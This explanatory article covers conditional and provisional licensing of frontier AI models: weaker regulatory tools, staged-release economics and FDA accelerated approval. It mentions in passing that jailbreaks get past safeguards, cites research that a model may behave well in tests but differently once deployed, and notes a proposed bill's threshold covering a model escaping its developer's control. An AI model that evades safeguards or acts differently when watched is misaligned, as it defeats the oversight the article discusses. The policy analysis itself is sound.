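# Conditional and provisional approval of frontier AI models

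## What does it mean to approve an AI model conditionally?

A conditional approval is permission to release a product, valid only while the holder meets stated terms. Regulators use it when a product looks promising but the evidence about it is incomplete. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, lets some drugs onto the market on early results and requires the maker to finish a further trial while patients are taking the drug. Since at least 2023, lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have debated whether governments should license the most capable AI models in a similar way. The debate gained a real example in 2026, when the US government required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the episode as a matter for Congress to consider.

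### Approval and its alternatives

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) says such models usually have four traits: they serve many purposes, cost a great deal to develop, can be used for harm as well as good, and can create risks for a whole society or economy, not only for individual users. The category has no clear boundary. A little further training may change what a finished model can do, so a regulator has to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

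Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before release, then uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. The regulator needs the tests to make an informed decision, and without the power to block a release, the testing requirement is only a disclosure rule. Firms also run more tests before release under this regime than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves.

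A licence is the legal permission such a regime issues, and it can cover different activities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The case for requiring a licence to develop is that someone could steal a model before its release, and that a developer may profit from a model in-house without ever releasing it. A licence can also depend on the company's conduct. A framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), would have made holding a licence conditional on maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

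A provisional approval lapses on a set date unless the regulator renews it or converts it into a full approval. An approval can be both conditional and provisional, with terms that apply throughout and an expiry date.

Governments have weaker tools than approval. The weakest is notification, where the developer tells the government what it is doing and releases the model without waiting for an answer. New York's RAISE Act works roughly like this. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by 1 January 2027 and, from that date, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties lets the state decide whether a model is released.

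Voluntary testing lets officials examine the model itself if the developer agrees. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can hand over certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service said this could leave gaps if a major developer declined, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the problem. A lawyers' commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, suggested that taking part might nonetheless prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that stays out risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny.

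Liability lets the release go ahead and makes the developer pay for harm afterwards, so nobody has to predict anything in advance. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* warns that rules applied before release usually risk being too prescriptive and harming innovation, and argues that independent audits would later help courts tell recklessness from a true accident. However, compensation arrives only after the injury, and once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, greater danger no longer strengthens the threat of a lawsuit. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval and liability coexist in many regulated fields, and Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 with both a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

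As of early December 2026, no general US federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has enacted none of them. The federal testing framework is voluntary, and the order behind it disclaims mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treats the framework as licensing in practice.

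### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who has to answer yes or no can err by approving something harmful or by holding back something useful. The first error tends to produce victims who can say what happened to them, while people who would have gained from a product that never appeared mostly don't know it. This gives officials a reason to fear the first error more, regardless of which does more harm.

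The same capability can make a frontier model both risky and useful to approve. A model that finds security flaws in software can help criminals, but it can also help the people trying to patch those flaws first. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including, where appropriate, "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold that the government sets. A regulator worried about misuse would want to withhold these same models, but delaying approval keeps them from hospitals as well as attackers.

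More testing reduces both errors but can't remove them, because some evidence comes only from real use. One reason is that tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need to run about three million to have a 95% chance. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

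Larger samples wouldn't fix the other weaknesses in testing. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find flaws, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that these tests tend to focus on scenarios people have already imagined. They compare red-teaming with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite research raising the concern that training may lead an advanced model to behave well in tests but differently in deployment.

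A developer limits what users can do with its model through safeguards such as classifiers, refusals, account checks and monitoring. After release, many people look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past those safeguards. These people are more numerous and varied than any test team. The model's benefits are just as hard to judge in the laboratory. For example, finding out whether the model helps small hospitals patch their systems faster requires evidence from small hospitals that use it.

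However, real use produces evidence only if someone collects it. A regulator that approves a model without conditions may know little more about it a year later.

### Five kinds of condition

Conditions are a way to gather that evidence while limiting how much can go wrong in the meantime. They come in five main kinds, which regulators can combine:

1. Limits on use: the model may write and review code, but may not run unattended on live computer networks.
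2. Limits on users: only vetted organisations get access, much as "more than 100 American institutions" regained Anthropic's model Mythos in 2026 while the public still waited for a related one, as *The Once and Future Fable 5* recounts.
3. Limits on scale: the developer may open no more than 50,000 accounts until the regulator raises the cap.
4. An expiry date: the permission ends after 180 days unless the regulator renews it.
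5. A duty to study or report after release: the developer must measure how often jailbreaks succeed in real traffic and deliver the results within six months.

A study of this last sort, when the developer has to complete it in order to keep the approval, is a post-approval study.

Three of the five conditions, the limits on use, users and scale, contain the damage while evidence is missing. The duty to study produces that evidence, and the expiry date forces somebody to review it. A cap on accounts without a required study is a fairly sensible precaution, but the regulator may know no more when it is time to lift the cap than it did on the first day.

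Whether a duty is a condition of approval also matters, because it changes what a company risks by ignoring it. According to The Paypers, California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will soon require it within 72 hours. Neither duty is a condition of approval. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. If the same duty were a condition of approval, a company that ignored it would put the model's release at risk.

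With written terms, the developer also knows beforehand what could make it lose its permission. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained of the administration's "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging them (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Even if a government that intervenes case by case makes the right decision each time, developers and their customers can't plan for the next one.

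### What happens if nobody acts

A breach usually doesn't end a conditional approval by itself, even when the approval is described as "valid only while its holder meets stated terms". Someone has to notice the breach, establish it and act on it, and the law has to settle what happens in the meantime. Some approvals continue until the regulator proves a breach, while others lapse unless the holder proves compliance, so two approvals with identical conditions can work quite differently.

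A developer might receive an approval on 1 March on the condition that it deliver a study of misuse by 1 September. If it doesn't deliver the study and the approval continues by default, the model stays on sale. To withdraw the approval, the regulator's staff must notice the missed deadline, ask for an explanation, gather evidence, hear the developer's side, reach a decision and perhaps defend it in court. The developer earns revenue throughout, so it benefits from delay even though it failed to do the study. Meanwhile, more customers build their work around the model, which makes a withdrawal more disruptive the longer it takes.

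If the approval instead expires on 1 September unless the developer has shown that it met the terms, the developer has a strong reason to finish early. It is also best placed to prove that it met them, because it holds most of the relevant information, including the records of what users do with the model.

The default matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If the study arrives on time but shows nothing clearly either way, the default determines whether the approval continues or lapses. Regulators usually attach conditions because the evidence is unclear, so the default will decide many of the hard cases. It also determines whether the regulator risks leaving a harmful model in use or taking away a useful one.

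If permission lapses because an understaffed regulator did not read the study in time, a developer that did everything right loses its product, and so does the hospital that depends on it. Officials who foresee this will be tempted to renew with little review. A statute can reduce the risk of an undeserved lapse by keeping the old permission in force while a timely renewal application is pending, but then the regulator's delay again favours the holder.

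A regulator's silence also matters at the moment of release, and American proposals differ sharply on its effect. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, so a developer that got no answer could not release its model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer release a model and keep it available unless a federal judge halted it at the Commerce Department's request. The department could make that request only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

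Approval regulation begins by requiring the firm to show that its product should be on the market. Once the regulator grants an approval with no end date, much of the burden of proof shifts to the regulator, which must then show that the product should not be on the market. Under a provisional approval, the burden stays with the firm. Legislators sometimes make their own laws provisional too. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, with the override ending then unless Congress renewed it, as Saxena (2026) explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

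### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these conditions depend on the developer still controlling the model after release, as it does with a hosted model. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another and get outputs back. Since every request passes through those servers, the developer can check who is asking, count the requests, block some of them, keep records and switch the model off.

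Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. A model can be partly open. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) as separate components. The weights matter most for approval, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Withholding the other components does not prevent changes. Lawfare noted that outsiders could alter the weights of Llama 3.2 even though Meta did not publish its training data.

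Conditions on an approval are hard to enforce once a model's weights can be downloaded. The regulator can't enforce a limit on users or a cap on scale, because there are no accounts to check and no one tracks total use. When the approval expires, the regulator can order the developer to take down the download page, but existing copies keep working. The developer can still be required to carry out a post-approval study, though it sees none of the traffic and would have to rely on what other people choose to publish. The regulator could instead place these duties on the companies that run the downloaded model. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this would work as well, since those companies may lack the expertise, money and inside knowledge of the model needed for rigorous testing.

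A regulator could still approve an open-weight release, but it would have to rely almost entirely on tests done beforehand, because no later order can recall the copies. For the same reason, publishing the weights of a hosted model requires a new decision. Theft would also release the weights irreversibly, but without a new decision, so approval of a hosted model implicitly depends on the developer's security.

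Open-weight models may also weaken conditions placed on hosted models. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, takes the open-weight model Kimi K3 as a sign that the gap between the leading proprietary and open-weight models "may be measured in quarters rather than years". If so, a limit on who may use a hosted model keeps its capabilities from everyone else for perhaps two or three quarters, until someone publishes a comparable model for download.

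## When is a conditional approval better than a yes or a no?

When a regulator conditionally approves a product, it accepts some harm now in exchange for evidence that will improve a bigger decision later. The following example uses invented numbers to show what determines whether this trade is very good or terrible.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. Releasing it to everyone is worth 100 if it is safe and −3,000 if it is dangerous. Full release then has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55. Refusal is worth 0, so a regulator who has to answer yes or no should say no, even though the model is probably safe.

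The regulator could instead allow release to 5% of users first. If benefits and harms both scale with the number of users, this first stage is worth 5% of −55, or −2.75. Suppose it detects 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one, and the regulator stops every flagged model. Full release afterwards gains 0.95 × 100 = 95 from safe models and loses 0.05 × 0.2 × 3,000 = 30 from dangerous models that the first stage missed, for a net value of 65. The whole plan is therefore worth 65 − 2.75 = 62.25.

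Nearly all of this comes from the regulator's ability to stop. If it ran the same first stage but had to proceed to full release whatever it found, the plan would be worth −57.75, so the ability to stop is worth 120. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to choose later with more information.

The first stage has to be reasonably good at detecting dangerous models. If it catches a share *d* of them, the plan is worth 95 − 150 × (1 − *d*) − 2.75, which beats refusal only when *d* is more than about 38%. Full release makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 3.2%, so a clean first stage has to lower the regulator's estimate from 5% to less than that. A stage that catches 80% of dangerous models lowers it to about 1%, but one that catches 20% lowers it only to about 4%, and the regulator would still have to refuse after a clean result.

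So far the comparison has left out the losses from waiting, which makes the staged plan look better than it is. The table includes an assumed loss from waiting for the first stage, equal to a tenth of the later release's value.

| Chance the model is dangerous | Full release now | Refusal | 5% of users first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.9 | 0 | 94.2 |
| 1% | 69 | 0 | 87.2 |
| 5% | −55 | 0 | 55.8 |
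| 10% | −210 | 0 | 16.5 |

With these numbers, an immediate yes is best when the chance of danger is below about 0.2%, refusal is best when it is above about 12%, and staging is best in between.

### When one user is enough

The example assumes that 5% of users cause 5% of the harm. This is plausible for bad medical advice or buggy code, but not for help with building a biological weapon, where one early user could cause all of the harm.

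In that case the first stage still brings only 5% of the benefit but carries the full risk, so it is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 3,000, or about −145. Even if the regulator then caught every dangerous model, full release would add only 95. The plan would still lose about 50, so refusal is better.

Most cases fall between these two. With the original 80% detection rate and no loss from waiting, the plan beats refusal as long as the first stage carries less than about 46% of the total harm. Harm can therefore be spread quite unevenly and the plan can still be better than refusal. Who gets early access can also matter much more than how many users do, since a thousand vetted hospitals may carry less risk than ten anonymous accounts.

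### When revocation fails

The example also assumes that a regulator who finds a danger can stop the model. Suppose instead that revocation sometimes fails, perhaps because a court blocks it or officials lose their nerve, and the model then goes on to full release. If revocation fails a quarter of the time, the plan's value drops from 62.25 to 32.25. If it fails half the time, the value drops to 2.25. Refusal is better once the failure rate exceeds about 52%, even though the first stage finds danger 80% of the time.

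The result is very different if the model needs a new decision before it can expand. A failed revocation then leaves a dangerous model with 5% of users for another period, which causes 150 units of harm instead of 3,000. Even if revocation always failed, the plan would still be worth 56.25. A regulator that doubts its ability to withdraw approvals therefore has strong reason to keep the first approval small and require a new one for expansion. These limits don't help with an open-weight model.

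### How much a small release reveals

The 80% detection rate is probably the most optimistic number in the example. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the rate of adoption, so a release at 5% of full scale reveals a dangerous product only 5% of the time. Under that assumption, a small first stage is nearly useless. Gans finds that a regulator who can reverse adoption should choose either full adoption at once or none at all.

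Releasing a model to everyone at once can be worthwhile even when the first period has an expected loss. With the numbers above, and the second period discounted by a tenth, the regulator could release the model to everyone for one period and withdraw it if it turned out to be dangerous. This is worth −55 + 0.9 × 95 = 30.5, which is better than refusal. It amounts to a provisional approval with no cap on users, and it carries a 5% chance of the full loss of 3,000.

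Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a regulator learns more from the first users than from later ones. In their model, the chance of getting an answer is (*n*/*κ*)^*α*, where *n* is the number of users, *κ* is the number that would guarantee an answer, and *α* is less than 1. If only a release to everybody guarantees an answer, testing on 5% of users gives one 22% of the time when *α* is 0.5 and 74% of the time when *α* is 0.1. If an answer always exposes a dangerous model, the staged plan in the example needs *α* to be below about 0.32.

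The right scale for a first stage surely depends on the danger. If a service would handle ten million conversations a day at full scale, a one-in-a-million failure would still occur about every two days at 5% scale, though someone would have to be looking for it to notice. Other harms appear only after wide or long use. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that has innocuous short-term effects but changes people's behaviour more broadly once it is deployed. That algorithm could pass a small, brief first stage, and the regulator would have learned almost nothing about its broader effects.

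In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy has two steps. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the product. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else about the risks, and the right tax would depend on each developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't see. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer limiting its own release to learn about risks.

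In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and they favoured combining testing with developer liability. The newer policy links testing to the approval decision, so the regulator can act on the results.

### Why a developer may not want the answer

All of these calculations assume that evidence arrives on its own. In practice, the developer usually has to produce it, and may be better off without it once sales have begun.

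A developer might earn $5 million a month under a conditional approval and think there is a 20% chance that its post-approval study will go badly and end the approval. If the approval lasts until the study is finished, each month of delay is worth an expected $1 million to the developer. If the developer already sells to everyone it wants to sell to, a good result brings in nothing extra, so the developer has no reason to hurry. Some drug companies with late confirmatory trials blamed slow patient enrolment, which Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) call "often a convenient excuse" in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*.

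A cap on sales can reverse this incentive. If a good result would lift the cap and raise revenue to $50 million a month, each month of delay costs the developer an expected 0.8 × $45 million = $36 million, so it will want to finish as soon as it can. An expiry date has the same effect only if the developer believes the regulator will enforce it.

Neither of these makes the developer want an informative study, though, because the developer wants to pass. In the worked example, a study that catches 80% of dangerous models lets 96% of all models through, and a study that catches 30% lets 98.5% through. An outsider would barely notice the difference in pass rates, but the plan's value to the public falls from 62.25 to −12.75. The regulator therefore has to settle the study's design before sales begin, including what happens if the result is inconclusive, because if that counts as a pass, the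 easiest way to pass is to run a study that can't find anything.

### Paying a firm to run the test

The opposite problem is that the firm never runs the study because it costs too much. Xu and colleagues, economists and operations researchers at Duke University, analyse conditional approval as a way to pay for it.

In the paper's model, a drug has been through small early trials and needs a large final one. The firm and the regulator share the same beliefs about how well the drug might work, but only the firm knows what the final trial would cost. The regulator doesn't pay the firm cash, but it can let the firm sell to part of the market during the trial, which is conditional approval. It can also offer what the paper calls leniency, a promise to grant final approval at a lower level of effectiveness than it would require once it had seen the results. Leniency always has a downside for the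 public, because it means keeping some drugs that aren't worth having.

The firm runs the trial if

cost of the trial ≤ *a* + (*λ*₀ + *λ*₁*a*) × *P*

where *a* is the share of the market it may sell to during the trial and *P* is its chance of final approval. The term *λ*₀ is what it would earn after final approval with no early sales, and *λ*₁ is the extra it would earn then because doctors and patients already knew the drug. The unit is the profit from selling to the whole market during the trial. Conditional approval raises *a*, and leniency raises *P*.

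If the regulator offered more generous terms to firms with expensive trials, a firm with a cheap trial would claim that its trial was expensive. Xu and colleagues prove that, when the drug's price never falls, the regulator can do no better than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which sets one share of the market and one threshold for final approval. Firms whose trials cost less than a cutoff accept and keep the difference, and the others decline. If generic competition later lowers the price, an offer of the same form achieves at least 97.5% of the theoretical maximum in their calibrated example.

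The best offer depends on how promising the drug is. In the calibration, the regulator shouldn't encourage a trial for the least promising drugs. For slightly better ones, it should encourage a trial only by being lenient about final approval. As prospects improve further, it should allow more early sales and become stricter about final approval, then reduce early sales once the prospect of final approval is enough incentive to run the trial. The most promising drugs should be allowed full sales immediately, with no leniency about final approval, because early sales are good for patients anyway.

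The calibration uses avelumab, a cancer drug, and imprecise estimates, by the paper's own account, of trial costs between $98 million and $631 million. In one case, the regulator expects an average dose to be worth about $15 less to the public than it costs. The paper's parameters imply that, without early sales or leniency, the firm would run the trial only if it cost less than about $440 million, which has a probability of about 64%. Letting the firm sell to roughly 43% of the market makes even the most expensive trial worth running. Those early sales cost the public about $29 million in expectation, but they make the trial certain to happen.

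Conditional approval raises the public's expected gain from $187 million to $270 million. Leniency alone would raise it to $231 million, and combining leniency with conditional approval adds nothing further in this case. The regulator knowingly lets people buy a drug it expects to be a bad deal because that is the cheapest way to find out whether the drug is worth buying.

Xu and colleagues also say that uncertain evidence alone shouldn't be the reason for restricting access, and that the regulator should ask whether limited access is enough to keep the firm going. Their advice differs from the worked example, where uncertainty is the whole reason for starting small, because their model assumes that toxicity is already known and that nobody learns anything from sales. Under those assumptions, selling to fewer patients provides no safety information, but neither assumption holds for a frontier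 AI model.

Two other assumptions matter for AI: the regulator's promises are binding, and a firm that accepts the offer completes the trial on time. The paper therefore shows how to get a firm to start a study but does not address the firm's temptation to prolong it. It also relies on withdrawal working routinely, because in the calibration the regulator should expect to withdraw 23% of the drugs whose expected value at the start was zero.

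The idea of using access to reward developers for doing studies still applies to AI. AI developers know much better than regulators what a good misuse study would cost them, and a regulator that grants more access than it takes to get the study done is giving too much. Leniency looks much less attractive because it would mean promising in advance to keep a model on the market even if it turned out to be somewhat harmful, and many of the people harmed would never have chosen to use it.

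### Deciding for now

Any decision the regulator can revisit, including a refusal, has the option value shown in the worked example. If evidence about a danger will arrive with time, such as from laboratory research, the regulator can say no for a year and then look again. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a society that learns about risks over time and find that gradual adoption is best. If evidence comes only from use, the regulator learns nothing by refusing for a year and then faces the same choice again.

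Waiting can also do permanent damage. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) examines a government deciding when to regulate pollution. Regulation has costs that can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but it also prevents damage that can't be undone, which favours acting sooner. AI approval involves the same trade-off. Approving a model can lead hospitals to reorganise around it, which is hard to reverse, while delaying approval can leave them without better defensive tools and exposed to hacks that do irreversible harm. A provisional approval is attractive when the regulator can keep both kinds of loss small until it knows more.

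*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In its model, the regulator caps the scale of a technology, adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, and lets the firm choose any scale below it. The paper proves that this gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, so if it stays below the cap, it has probably seen something that would worry the regulator too. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that without a hard limit the worst case can be unboundedly bad, because a firm may stay just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator would stop.

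An adjustable cap has another advantage over leniency. A regulator that promised leniency will want to break its promise when a weak result comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among policies with the same guarantee, their cap is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon later, at least when the technology can take only a finite number of scales.

Even with these guarantees, a regulator needs probabilities. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo sets the cap using an initial probability that the technology is harmful and knowledge of how bad the harm would be at each scale. A regulator assessing a new frontier model may have neither.

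In the worked example, staging is the best choice if the probability that the model is dangerous is anywhere between 0.2% and 12%, so a regulator who can't tell 1% from 10% can still choose it. Uncertainty about the size of the harm is a bigger problem, because estimates of catastrophic harm can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a dangerous model would do 30,000 of damage instead of 3,000, the first stage would have to catch more than 98% of dangerous models to beat refusal, even if the delay itself caused no loss.

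A regulator in this position can size the first stage according to the largest loss it is willing to accept. If full release could do 3,000 units of harm, 5% exposure could do 150 and 1% could do 30, however likely that harm is. This works only if harm scales with exposure, so it doesn't protect against a single user with a biological weapon. It also works only for the first stage. Before allowing a wider release, the regulator has to judge how likely it is that a dangerous model would have looked safe in the first stage.

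## How does FDA accelerated approval work, and were the promised studies done?

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let companies sell some drugs before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better, provided the companies study this afterwards. Many companies did finish these studies once their drugs were on sale, but often late, and the results didn't always settle whether patients benefited.

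### Origins in the AIDS epidemic

In the 1980s, the FDA's usual process was far too slow for people with HIV. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute, recalled in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that they couldn't get an experimental drug outside a clinical trial, and that the agency then took several years to approve one. The activist group ACT UP confronted FDA officials and, according to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, won changes that sped up approvals by two years or more.

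Faster reviews could not shorten the trials themselves. To prove that an HIV drug keeps people alive, a trial has to run until enough patients in the comparison group have died or become seriously ill, whereas a blood measurement may change within months. In 1991, the FDA approved an HIV drug called ddI based on blood measurements. "We took a risk," FDA commissioner David Kessler said in April 1992, though he thought events had on balance proved the agency right, according to the trade publication BioWorld.

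That month the FDA proposed a rule to make the approach general. Paul Leber, the agency's director of neuropharmacology, objected that the law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. He found this hard to reconcile with relying on "the speculations of experts" about unproven measurements, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*. Despite his objection, the FDA published its final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), on 11 December.

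Another HIV treatment, ddC, was one of the first drugs approved under the policy. An FDA advisory committee later concluded that the agency should rescind the accelerated approval of ddC in combination with the older drug AZT. But the committee voted eleven to one in favor of ddC alone for patients who couldn't tolerate AZT or had deteriorated on it, according to Pink Sheet's *Roche's Hivid (ddC) Is Equivalent to ddI as Monotherapy*.

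The pathway has since become mostly a route for cancer drugs. In its first decade, 65% of accelerated approvals were for infectious diseases, but from 2012 to 2021, 83% were for cancer, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, by Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues at the drug company Amgen (2022).

### From application to final decision

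An accelerated approval goes through six steps:

1. The company shows that its drug is for a serious or life-threatening disease and offers patients something that existing treatments don't.
2. It runs trials that measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival.
3. The FDA decides whether the drug's effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, meaning an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive.
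4. The company and the FDA agree on a confirmatory trial to test whether the predicted benefit is real, and the FDA puts the deadlines in its approval letter.
5. The company sells the drug, usually while the trial is still running.
6. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval into an ordinary one. If the trial fails, or the company delays it unreasonably, the FDA may ask the company to withdraw the drug and can start proceedings if the company refuses.

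The FDA approves drugs for particular uses, called indications. A drug can therefore lose approval for one use and stay on the market for others.

An accelerated approval is conditional but has no expiry date, so the drug stays on sale if a study deadline passes and nobody acts. The FDA doesn't normally cap sales either, so accelerated approval is much closer to a full release with required follow-up studies than to a small first stage.

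The third step leaves a lot to judgement. The FDA accepts some surrogates for ordinary approval because many trials have validated them. Lower LDL cholesterol, for example, reliably predicts fewer heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Accelerated approval is for surrogates without such proof. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) noted in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) that neither federal law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely".

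The FDA interpreted "reasonably likely" very loosely in 2016 when it approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Patients with this disease make almost no functional dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to make a benefit reasonably likely, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of drugs. In the trials, dystrophin stayed below 1% and patients did no better on a six-minute walking test.

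In 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as a fallback after an advisory committee voted against ordinary approval. The FDA relied on a surrogate measure, the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaque from the brain. Surrogates are supposed to stand in for clinical results that aren't available yet, but aducanumab's clinical results already existed and had failed to persuade the committee. Three committee members resigned over the approval.

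To find out whether such cases were typical, the inspector general's staff examined the files on 24 of the 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2021. They chose 10 because people they interviewed had called those approvals concerning, and picked the other 14 at random. Aducanumab was one of the 24, and two of the others raised similar kinds of concern: eteplirsen and hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to prevent preterm birth. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both.

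The sample deliberately included drugs with bad reputations, so three in 24 probably overstates how common the problem is. However, the staff checked only whether the FDA had followed its usual process, not whether its decisions were right. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when its internal accelerated approval council must advise on an application, but the FDA did not agree.

### How well do surrogates predict benefit?

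A surrogate is good if changing it with a drug also changes the outcome. Accompanying the disease isn't enough. Fever accompanies many infections, for example, but a drug that only lowers the fever doesn't cure them. The best way to test a surrogate is to look across many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

In Alzheimer's research, for example, companies ran large, late-stage trials of eight antibodies that clear amyloid plaque. The antibodies cleared it well, but only two of the eight showed any sign of slowing cognitive decline, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

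Joshua Wallach of Emory University led a systematic search for this kind of evidence, published in *JAMA* as *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). His team took 37 surrogates from the FDA's list, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. They found no meta-analyses for 22 of the surrogates and 54 for the other 15. Those 54 covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Correlations were available for 59 of the pairings, and the team classed only ten as strong, meaning a coefficient of at least 0.85.

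The other surrogates may still be useful, because a missing meta-analysis may only mean that nobody has done one. *Confirming Hope*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that FDA officials have indicated they also consider other evidence, including signs that a surrogate lies on the causal path of the disease. This is reasonable, but a causal theory also supported the use of amyloid plaque as a surrogate.

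Even when a drug helps, a surrogate endpoint can overstate the benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites research in which trials that relied on surrogates overestimated the benefits of treatment by more than 40%. A drug can also improve a surrogate while causing harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone was approved in 1999 because it lowered blood glucose, but later trials found that it did not reduce cardiovascular risk and that it increased hospitalizations for heart failure. A confirmatory trial that measures survival can detect this kind of harm because it counts deaths from side effects.

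### How many trials were late?

Estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers have counted different things. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 trials that the FDA required for 140 indications it approved between January 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of 3.5 years to finish the trials. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late.

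Half of the late trials eventually satisfied the FDA, a median of one year after the deadline. In three cases, companies withdrew the indication after the deadline. The remaining 24 trials were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in September 2022, counted approvals rather than trials. Of the 278 granted since 1992, 104 (37%) still had incomplete trials. Many of the approvals were recent, as BioPharma Dive pointed out, with 70 of the 278 granted in 2020 and 2021. Only 35 of the 104 had a trial past its original completion date, though four of these were between five and nearly 12 years late.

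Beakes-Read and colleagues called only three of the same 278 approvals delinquent. They set aside 77 pending approvals that were less than 3.2 years old, the median time to conversion. Among the 30 older ones, they treated a trial as on time if it was meeting its original deadline or a revised one. Twelve of the 30 were on time only by a revised deadline, and the FDA didn't routinely publish the new dates. In another five cases, the confirmatory trial had failed to show a benefit but the drug was still on sale.

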